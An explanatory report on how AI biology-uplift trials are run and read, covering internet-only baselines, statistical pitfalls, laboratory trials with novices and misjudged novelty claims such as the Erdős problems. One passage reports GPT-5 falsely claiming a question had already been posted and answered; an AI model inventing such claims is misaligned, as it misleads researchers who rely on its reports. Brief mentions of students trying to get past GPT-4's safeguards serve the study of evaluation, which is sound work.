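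The 100 participants in OpenAI's trial worked alone on five written tasks, which covered unrelated subjects so that nobody would learn a complete process by taking part. An outside specialist marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second specialist checked the marks. Access to the model raised the mean accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for the students. It raised the completeness score by 0.82 for the biologists and 0.41 for the students.

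These gains were not statistically significant, partly because of the method. The researchers compared many outcomes, which makes it more likely that one will look impressive by luck, so they required stronger evidence for each. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy. The stricter standard is normal practice, but it makes a real gain easier to miss, which the company considered the more serious error.

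Scores for innovation were low in every group. Participants could complete the tasks with well-known techniques and had little reason to invent others, so the low scores don't show that GPT-4 couldn't help with anything new. The model didn't save time, and each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes with or without it.

The researchers also examined the participants' searches and concluded that sensitive published material was easier to find than they had expected. This is evidence about the second test of availability, whether a person can locate the information. It is much weaker evidence about the fifth, and OpenAI thought laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the obstacles.

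### Knowledge tests with 2025 models

Zhang's trial, by researchers at the company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio, produced a much larger effect. The 57 participants were novices, and those with AI could use several leading models from 2025. They worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is in fact a ratio of odds, not of accuracies:

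Odds = P(correct) ÷ P(incorrect)

An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. Zhang reports an adjusted rise from about 5% to over 17%, so "about three and a half times as accurate" is a better description. If the baseline were exactly 5%, the ends of the interval would correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%. The difference between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies is larger when the baseline is high, because the same odds ratio would take a group from 50% to only 81%.

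The average also conceals wide differences between tasks:

| Task | Novices with the web | Novices with the web and models | Experts with the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | No score given |
| A long design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | No score given |

On the design task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the internet-only group did about as well as the group with models. This suggests that much of a model's usual contribution may come from finding the right source. But it is only weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and the models, which didn't receive the paper, sometimes refused to answer.

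The trial has another weakness. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, including those in the first two rows of the table. They alternated between using models for one task and only the web for the next, rather than being assigned at random. This let the researchers compare each person with themselves, but something a person learned from a model could have helped them on a later web-only question, which would raise the apparent baseline. The other 47 participants could program, and each typically did one coding task under one condition.

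### Writing a plan and revising one

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon, separately measured how much a model helps people write a plan and how much it helps them revise one, which most trials combine. In the biology part of their study, 45 novices wrote a plan using the web alone and then revised it with a model. Another 45 wrote a plan with the web alone and stopped there, and 49 had the model from the start. To measure help with writing, the researchers compared the 49 plans with the 90 first drafts from the other two groups. For help with revising, they compared the 45 revised plans with the same people's first drafts.

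Specialists scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model, an unnamed system that Amazon had not yet released. They found no material improvement in biology from using the model. They rated some of its biology instruction as equal to an expert's, so good instruction alone did not lead to much better plans.

In the revising comparison, nobody revised a plan without the model. People usually improve a draft when they return to it, and that improvement would be counted as help from the AI. This would exaggerate uplift, so it can't explain why the researchers found none in biology. A bigger reason for caution is that a gain had to meet their standard for material uplift in both comparisons, so a model that helped people write plans but not revise them would fall short. Gupta and colleagues report that the two measures changed significantly in opposite directions in at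 least one of the four fields they studied.

### Trials with expert participants

The baseline for trained biologists matters too. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders counted how many of 18 critical errors each protocol contained. Any one of these errors would make the procedure fail.

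The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, which had just six people, so one strong or weak performance could have changed its average substantially. No participant in any group produced a complete protocol.

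An earlier group, using the still older Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group using its successor. Anthropic notes that the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The extra day may have helped, or the group may have contained better biologists. Either way, differences between groups apparently mattered as much as a generation of model development, which is a good reason to run a new internet-only group when testing each new model rather than reuse a score from an earlier trial.

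The same card describes a second "uplift trial", in which all ten participants had the model. It mentions no internet-only group. Graders could compare the results with those of earlier models but couldn't measure uplift over the public baseline.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on experts' ratings and automated tests, and reported no internet-only group for its exercises with people. In one exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists on ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but that is their own estimate of the baseline, made just after using the model. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant specialists' work from the general biologists', which suggests that the model narrowed the gap between them. A group of general biologists with only internet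 access would have tested this directly.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* makes the stronger claim that another model could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". That claim depends on what is publicly available as well as on what the model can do. An internet-only group can't prove that a capability is unavailable everywhere, but it can show whether capable people fail to acquire it from ordinary sources in a reasonable time.

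### The Active Site laboratory trial

Written tests can't show whether people could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

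The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All took a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to groups, so that the groups would start with similar skills. Those in the model group could use the latest systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block risky biology questions. Staff who assessed the samples knew participants only by code.

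The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group succeeded (6.6%), as did 4 of the 77 in the model group (5.2%). The researchers used a one-sided test of whether the model group did better, so the P value was bound to be high (0.759) because that group did slightly worse.

The baseline is uncertain because it rests on only five successes, and a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 15%. Success rates also varied widely between tasks, so no single figure could describe what these novices could do with public sources. In the internet-only group, 55.3% succeeded at growing cells, which requires clean handling and the ability to recognize healthy cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be harder, because people normally learn it from a mentor. But fewer people completed the whole sequence than they had expected.

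The model group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding, but the difference just missed significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This second comparison is less trustworthy than it looks, because people may have stopped attending because of how their work was going, and excluding them may mean the two groups are no longer alike.

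After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers built a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks and allowed the tasks to differ in difficulty. They used it to estimate that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so the interval includes both no effect and a moderate reduction in the success rate. The estimate is above 1 because the group with AI access did better on four of the five tasks, even though slightly fewer people in that group completed the core sequence.

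Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This supports the idea that AI helped people start and make progress, but the 22 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

The participants' records help explain why this progress didn't lead to more finished work. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often recommended the wrong materials for the more technical DNA work. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

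During the trial, people in the internet-only group became more convinced that an AI model would have helped them, while those who had one became less convinced that it did. This is a reason to be wary when participants in any study say what they could or couldn't have done without AI.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller test at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a version of the classroom exercise with *E. coli* in which the bacteria also had to make a protein. On the first attempt, one of the five people with only the web completed all three days, compared with three of the five who also had ChatGPT o1. If four of the ten would have succeeded with or without ChatGPT, chance alone would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time.

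The results after a second attempt are unclear. The paper reports that one more person in the internet-only group succeeded, which would make two of five, but then gives the total as three of five. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so even the correct total would overstate what novices can do with the web alone.

The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because people without AI could mostly do it. They suggest making future tasks harder for the internet-only group by limiting time, withholding some materials or mislabelling samples. This might show whether a model is good at diagnosing problems, but the internet-only score would no longer estimate what people can ordinarily do with public information.

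During preparations for the pilot, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The version with o1 seemed to solve this, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Both laboratory studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier. The Active Site participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Models have improved considerably since, so neither study can show how much a late-2026 model would help the same people. Their internet-only results are still useful evidence of what beginners can do without AI.

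### Questions designed to defeat a search engine

Trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators also look for indirect evidence that information is hard to find. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions concern practical laboratory problems, often with images, and its writers intended the answers to be impossible to find online (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Expert virologists with web access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

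If experts can search the web and still get most of the answers wrong, the answers are probably not easy to find, and a model that gets them right must be providing something that a search engine doesn't. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, far above the experts.

A score of 22% sounds like near-ignorance, but it may not be. A harmless question in this style might show a photograph of a disappointing bacterial plate with five statements about what went wrong, and ask the reader to pick out every true one. A single mistake loses the mark. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five right in 22% of cases:

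0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.22

By the same calculation, a score of 58% corresponds to judging about 90% of the statements correctly. The model is still well ahead, but the gap now looks more like that between a good specialist and a better one. These figures are only illustrative, because real questions vary in length and their statements aren't independent.

The experts also worked under limits that a determined person wouldn't face. According to Zhang, they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. An answer they didn't find in that time might still be in an old thesis, or a labmate might know it. A question can also be hard because competent specialists disagree about the answer.

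The test does not measure what a novice could do with a correct answer. It supplies a well-framed question in technical language, whereas a beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why high scores on such tests did not translate into more success in their laboratory. Ho and Berg reasonably argue that a model that does badly on these questions probably adds little risk, but that a high score is hard to interpret.

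Other benchmarks don't try to exclude searchable answers. In ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench set, the test-writers put errors into public protocols and ask the model to find them. Ho and Berg point out that a real user could just open the correct protocol. Repairing the damaged version shows that a model has some understanding of laboratory work, but not that it gives users more than the web does.

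Search-proof questions can also become searchable when someone posts them online. A few of Zhang's participants found questions from LAB-Bench and another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full. The researchers stopped collecting answers for Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers.

### What distorts the internet-only score

Time limits, the most obvious source of error, may matter less than they seem to. Only two of OpenAI's participants failed to finish within their five hours, and the median time was just over three hours. Most people evidently stopped because they thought their answers were good enough, and someone with a strong motive might have kept going.

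Effort may therefore be a bigger problem than time. Most of the people who answered Zhang's written questions were paid by the hour, with no reward for good results. This gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to keep reading when the first few articles didn't help. Low effort probably hurts the internet-only group more, because searching takes more work than asking a model. If so, the trial will underestimate what people can do with the internet alone and overstate uplift. Nobody seems to have tested this by paying some participants for correct answers.

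The rules of a test can also lower the baseline. Hong and colleagues let participants read online forums but not post on them, blocked email and messaging, and banned private study outside the sessions. These rules helped control the comparison, but they left the internet-only group with nobody to ask, while the other group could keep questioning a model. Part of any uplift measured this way comes from being able to ask questions, some of which people on a forum might have answered.

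AI answers inside search engines push the baseline the other way. If some of the internet-only group use AI and benefit as much as the model group, then:

Measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − share of the internet-only group using AI)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it. If a quarter of the internet-only group read AI summaries in their search results and succeed at the higher rate, the group's success rate rises to 15% and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. Zhang had participants use a search results page without the summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group later admitted to occasional use. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions.

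One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a much greater problem here than in drug trials, where the control group can't easily get hold of the drug. Others suggested an amnesty at the end, when people could admit to breaking the rules without losing anything. There is also a difficulty of definition, because ordinary search now includes AI. Researchers who remove it get a cleaner measure of what AI adds, but their internet-only group is using a web that most people no longer see. (Whether to compare a new model with earlier AI is a separate choice.)

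Refusals affect the results of the group with a model. In OpenAI's trial, the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions, while the students had the ordinary one and spent time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The students' smaller gain may therefore reflect the version they used as well as their lack of experience. Refusals belong in a test of a product with its safeguards on, but they are misleading if the aim is to learn what the model could do for someone who had removed them. In Zhang's trial, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

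Graders can also mistake length for knowledge. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 tended to submit longer answers with more relevant details, while people using the web didn't always write down everything they had found. A marking scheme for the onion slide might list eight details. A student who learned seven from the web but wrote down five, because the other two seemed obvious, would get a lower mark than one who pasted in a model's answer containing seven and understood only four. Researchers could check for this by asking everyone the same short questions about each detail afterwards.

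Graders may be able to tell from the style of an answer who used a model, which would undermine the blind grading. Zhang found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often formatted as a list of steps. Style can't affect multiple-choice scores, and it should have little effect on laboratory results, because the sample either meets the standard or doesn't.

Nearly all these trials have small samples. OpenAI's had 25 people in each of four groups, so it could reliably detect only gains of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary) or more, even before the correction for multiple comparisons. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished the core tasks, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A researcher would need about 350 beginners in each group to have an 80% chance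 of detecting the 10-point uplift in the onion example. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, across all fields, had a median of 110 participants in total.

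## Why do machine-learning researchers misjudge what is new in biology?

Most claims about AI and biology are not based on a trial. Instead, someone reads a model's answer and decides how surprising it is, often a machine-learning researcher, who builds or tests AI models and may never have worked in a laboratory. One could test these researchers' judgement directly by showing them and biologists the same answers and asking both groups which statements were already public. The best-documented evidence is less direct and comes from claims of novelty that people had to withdraw or qualify, and from studies of how well specialists judge novelty and predict results. This evidence shows how the mistakes happen, but not whether machine-learning researchers make them more often than biologists.

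Several of the cases come from mathematics, which helps because an old paper usually either contains a proof or doesn't, so a dispute about novelty can end within hours.

### Why routine advice can look rare

Suppose a software engineer who tests AI models asks one why the fruit flies in a school genetics class keep dying in mouldy jars. The answer includes the name of a preservative to mix into the flies' food, only after the cooked food has cooled a little, and advice to keep newly arrived flies apart for a few weeks in case they carry mites. The engineer, who has never read a fly-keeping manual, suspects that the answer contains inside knowledge. A geneticist who works with flies would recognise it as advice for new students. Both judge how rare the information is by how often they have come across it.

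Searching may strengthen the engineer's suspicion, because a search for "fruit flies" and "mould" is likely to bring up tips on getting rid of the flies. A search for *Drosophila*, the name biologists use, would soon turn up the recipes and care guides that fly laboratories post online. An engineer who doesn't know that name makes an honest search, finds nothing relevant and reports the advice as unpublished.

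Fluent, detailed writing adds to the impression. Experts typically give exact temperatures and name chemicals, but a language model can produce such details just as easily whether a fact is common, rare or false. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes, it replied that one of them had already posted the question on a website and received an answer. Both claims were false. Guruswami and Gopalan could check this from memory, but the engineer can't check the fly food that way.

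Researchers can also mistake a model's refusal for proof that the information is secret. A refusal shows only that the question resembled those the developer had decided to block, and a developer can block a whole subject without checking which answers are in textbooks. In a hypothetical example, 95 of 100 questions on a subject have textbook answers, and a filter blocks 80% of those and 90% of the rest. It blocks 76 textbook questions and four or five others, so about 94% of its refusals concern textbook material.

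Researchers can make the same mistake when they interpret high benchmark scores. According to a post published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result doesn't show that the model knew things the rest of the world didn't, because a model can reach expert level on a test made entirely from public material. In late 2024 the blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out that OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 81% on ProtocolQA, the test built from altered public protocols, while human experts with Google had scored about 79%. On another test, whose writers meant the answers to be obscure to outsiders, a near-final version of o1-preview scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no score for human experts.

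OpenAI had concluded from these tests that the model could not meaningfully help novices, but Planned Obsolescence argued that the scores didn't establish that either. It also noted that GPT-4o apparently scored close to zero by itself on a set of long-form biology questions, yet novices who used it rose from 20–30% to 50–70%. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two reports. If it didn't, a model's score alone can be a very poor guide to how much it helps a user.

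### Assuming that public means within reach

Machine-learning researchers can make the opposite mistake. They know that a language model learns from existing text, much of it public, so they may assume that any information it produces was already available and that a user gains nothing by getting it from a model.

This skips most of the five tests of availability. A fact can be in a model's training data because it appeared once, in a scanned appendix that no ordinary reader would find. The novices in Zhang's study could search the whole web but answered only about 5% of the biology questions correctly.

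The same person can make both mistakes in one day. The engineer might be astonished by the fly-food advice, then decide the model was useless after a colleague shows them the manual. The class teacher, who had been losing flies for a month, could reasonably still find the model useful.

### A classroom exercise without a comparison group

In an early demonstration of this kind in 2023, Soice and colleagues had three small groups of untrained students question chatbots. Peppin and colleagues report that Soice's team took the results as a sign that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic accessible to many people, including those with little laboratory experience.

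Peppin and colleagues criticised the exercise for having no internet-only group. Without one, that conclusion is unproven, though it could still be true. The exercise took place in a classroom, not at an AI company, so it is a better example of a missing comparison than of ignorance of biology.

The exercise was so small that adding a few web-only groups would not have settled much. Suppose there had been three groups on each side, and every chatbot group had succeeded while every web-only group had failed. If the chatbots made no difference and three of the six groups were going to succeed anyway, chance would still produce that split one time in 20.

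Peppin and colleagues took the lack of a significant gain in the later RAND and OpenAI trials as evidence that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. This slightly overstates what such small trials can show, though they also noted that the researchers behind the exercise and the RAND trial had called their findings exploratory and had not ruled out risks from better models.

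### Ten "unsolved" problems in old papers

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of unsolved problems across more than 1,500 papers. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to search the literature on a problem listed as open, and it returned a reference to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then found overlooked solutions to nine more.

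Sellke announced in October that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that the model had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references to solutions that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted their mistake.

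Weil had taken "open" to mean that nobody had solved the problem. Bubeck and colleagues, including Weil, Sawhney and Sellke, explained a month later that the label roughly meant at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and not found one. An evaluator who marks a biological claim as unpublished because a search didn't find it makes the same mistake.

It would be equally wrong to dismiss the result as just a literature search, since professionals had already tried one. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on a problem that turned out to have been solved in 1976, in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Several of the solutions that GPT-5 located were harder to find:

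| Problem | Why people had missed the solution |
|---|---|
| 339 | Erdős posed it in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have led to the answer |
| 515 | The authors of the solution proved something more general, in different vocabulary, and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem |
| 1043 | The answer is a brief aside between two theorems, and most of the supporting work is in an earlier paper in German |

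For part of problem 750, GPT-5 found a paper on a slightly different question and added the easy step connecting it to the problem. A pre-AI search engine could not have made that inference from public facts. These solutions had been public for decades, but in practice they failed the second test of availability even for specialists.

### How many new solutions survive a careful check

Google DeepMind and its academic partners ran a larger exercise more cautiously. In December 2025 they gave an AI research agent called Aletheia all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how the results shrank:

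| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people judged technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős had meant to ask | 13 |
| Answers with no earlier solution in the literature, as far as the team could tell | 4 |

The last figure was originally nine. It fell as the team searched further, consulted outside experts and published a first version, and every reduction came from problems with the literature rather than errors in the mathematics. Checking whether the solutions were already known, and whether they answered the intended question, took longer than any other step. One answer appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently written without knowing that it solved an Erdős problem. Another problem was a variant of a question in a 2012 Chinese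 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Feng and colleagues think these Erdős problems stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Some of the surviving solutions were at the level of student exercises, so anyone who found them earlier may not have thought them worth publishing. Terence Tao, a mathematician who keeps a public record of AI work on the problems, suggests in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* that a problem may have stood for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it. Many questions about laboratory technique have probably gone unanswered for the same reason.

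*From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises Tao's record. By one of its two counts, AI systems had produced 57 solutions with little human involvement and no known comparable earlier work. For another 24, people later found comparable work in the literature. So about 30% of the solutions that at first seemed to have no precedent did have one. The true share may be higher, because people are still finding old papers.

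### Google's co-scientist and a question about bacteria

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of AI agents that propose, debate and revise hypotheses. In 2025 it drew attention for answering a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had studied the question for years and had worked out the mechanism by experiment, but had not published it. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's experimental finding.

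Some coverage went further, including Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. Comparing ten years with two days is misleading because Penadés's team had spent much of its time on experiments, which the co-scientist didn't do. Without those experiments, nobody would have known that the co-scientist's top hypothesis was right. The researchers also gave it a well-framed question. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explained that they had set it questions they had already explored.

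A 2023 paper by the team had also partly anticipated the answer. It described how these pieces of DNA take parts from viruses that infect bacteria, and the co-scientist had that paper. At the time, the team thought the parts had to come from a virus in the same cell. They later discovered that the parts could also come from outside the cell. Penadés has said that everything the system needed was already published, but in different places, and that the system put it together.

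This makes the hypothesis an inference from public facts, and apparently a hard one, since the researchers who published the 2023 paper did not draw it straight away. The system may have drawn it because it overlooked the supposed limit that had held them back. To find out how hard the inference was, somebody would have had to give other microbiologists the same question, the same paper and two days. Google DeepMind (2026) has since published its Co-Scientist research in Nature and begun offering the system to individual researchers, so similar claims are likely to become more common.

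### Missing reused ideas in one's own field

Unfamiliarity with biology may not be the whole explanation, because *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) gives reason to doubt that machine-learning researchers judge novelty well in their own subject. The study covers AI-written research proposals and papers about machine learning, mostly on language processing. In an earlier study by Si and colleagues, experts who had no particular reason to suspect copying rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones.

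Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written documents and told them to assume that the work was plagiarised and look for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that the AI had combined significant parts of two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors to confirm every score of 4 or 5.

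They confirmed that 12 documents (24%) reused earlier work to this extent, or 18 (36%) including cases where they couldn't reach the original authors. The confirmed cases included two of the four AI-written proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. The software that generated the proposals checked them for copying by comparing each one with similar papers, but it discarded only about 1% of them and passed every document that later scored 5.

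All 50 documents were AI-written, so the study can't show how human proposals would fare if experts searched them for borrowed ideas in the same way. Researchers borrow from each other too, and an expert asked to find overlap will probably find some. The proposals also came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It is safer to conclude that experts in a field can easily miss a borrowed idea in new wording, and that they find many more when they look for the source.

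Guruswami and Gopalan had the same experience with their question about codes. After several wrong answers, GPT-5 gave them an elegant and correct proof of half of the solution, and they worked out the other half themselves. They were delighted to have settled a question they had wondered about for years, but then learned that Noga Alon had published the full result nearly three years earlier and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his.

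### When the answer really is new

In 2026 it stopped being safe to assume that an impressive AI result was already in an old paper, despite the many earlier false alarms. In May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's famous problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August, all with computer-checked proofs.

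*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls the AI solutions to the unit distance conjecture and two other Erdős problems "a watershed moment". Bloom had corrected Weil less than a year before. The two cases differ in how many people had worked on the problems. Mathematicians had written numerous papers on these three, including partial solutions, so a complete solution could hardly have gone unnoticed. For an obscure problem, failing to find a solution in the literature is weak evidence that none exists, because few people ever had reason to publish or remember one.

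A result can also be new without containing a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research. They add that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to tell whether an idea is significant. Checking a proof by computer confirms that it is correct but doesn't compare it with the literature.

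Public announcements also leave out failures. To measure a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 important Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI models up to $300 each per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. An evaluator assessing a surprising claim about biology should therefore start with no strong assumption either way, and ask how many specialists would have noticed if somebody had published it.

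### What specialists expected from the Active Site trial

Specialists can also misjudge the baseline in their own field. Before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts, from which the last two columns follow:

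| | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected the models to help more than they did, but the virologists' biggest mistake was expecting more than four times as many people to succeed with the internet alone as actually did. They may have overestimated what people could do with public information because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although the survey can't confirm that. The engineer in the fly example made a different mistake, which was to underestimate how much information was public.

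The virologists may have been close on the ratio. Hong and colleagues pooled the trial's evidence and estimated that models would multiply the success rate on the core sequence by 1.32. But the 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35, so it is also consistent with the superforecasters' ratio. The forecasting groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters took a second survey and again estimated the chance of a large, human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that only 7% of novices with models would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026. That may be an overcorrection, because it allows for very little improvement in the models or in people's skill at using them.

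The survey had no separate group of machine-learning researchers. Adding one to the next such survey would be an easy way to compare them directly with biologists, at least on how well they estimate what novices can do.

### Checking a surprising claim before announcing it

Weil could easily have avoided his mistake by asking Bloom what the label meant. An announcement needs at least a search in the field's own vocabulary and an accurate account of what that search covered. It can also help to ask the model in a fresh conversation. GPT-5 had given the proof for the codes question without its source, but GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper when somebody later asked what was known about the question. An automatic check is not enough, though, as the plagiarism filter showed. Mathematicians have also begun posting their failed searches on Bloom's site, which saves others from repeating them and gives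 a rough indication that a problem may really be open.

Someone other than the person who found an example should judge whether it is new. A researcher who reads 200 answers and picks out the most surprising one has probably selected for unfamiliarity, and may have selected for error. A specialist should therefore see a random sample of the answers as well, and be asked to look for sources rather than rate how novel each answer seems. The specialist's field should match the subject, since a virologist may know no more about keeping fruit flies than a machine-learning researcher does.

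The announcement should also state what the evaluator compared the model with. Readers can't tell this from "The model revealed expert knowledge of fly breeding." A more useful version, with invented figures, would be "Two fly geneticists found all of this advice in standard guides within ten minutes, but only 4 of 20 biology teachers found it in an hour with the web alone."

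## Which year's public tools should a new model be compared with?

When evaluators report what people achieved "with the web alone", they also need to say what the web included at the time. In 2021 a search engine returned links to pages that people had written. By 2026 it often shows an AI-written answer above the links, some of the linked pages are AI-written too, and anyone can download an open-weight model. If all of this counts as public, each new model is compared with a higher baseline than the last one was, and its measured uplift may shrink even if it helps novices more than any earlier model.

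### Three possible baselines

Evaluators can compare a new model with at least three baselines. A fixed baseline is the public sources and tools that existed on some earlier date. An AI-free baseline is today's public sources without any AI. A moving baseline is today's public sources plus the AI models people can already use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 38% of beginners complete the classroom exercise with harmless *E. coli* when they have a new model. Its uplift depends on the comparison:

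| What the comparison group could use | Success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources of 2021 | 20% | 18 points |
| Public sources of 2026, without AI | 26% | 12 points |
| Public sources of 2026, with earlier AI models | 35% | 3 points |

All of these figures are correct. Of the 18 points, six come from non-AI improvements such as clearer videos and a more forgiving kit, nine from earlier models, and three from the new one. The 12-point figure measures what AI as a whole has changed, but someone deciding about this particular release may care more about the 3 points.

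The fixed baseline is also hard to measure. An evaluator today could limit a search engine to pages from before 2022, but couldn't bring back dead links and discontinued kits, or find many participants who have never used a chatbot. Unless somebody tested an internet-only group on the same task in 2021, the evaluator has to estimate the baseline.

An AI-free baseline is more practical. Zhang and the Active Site team both tried to keep their internet-only groups from using AI, though participants could still find web pages written with it. This baseline could even fall over time if people ask chatbots their questions and stop posting the answers on public forums.

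A moving baseline is the easiest to set up, because participants can use whatever tools they normally would. But the result goes out of date as soon as somebody releases a better model.

### What company policies say

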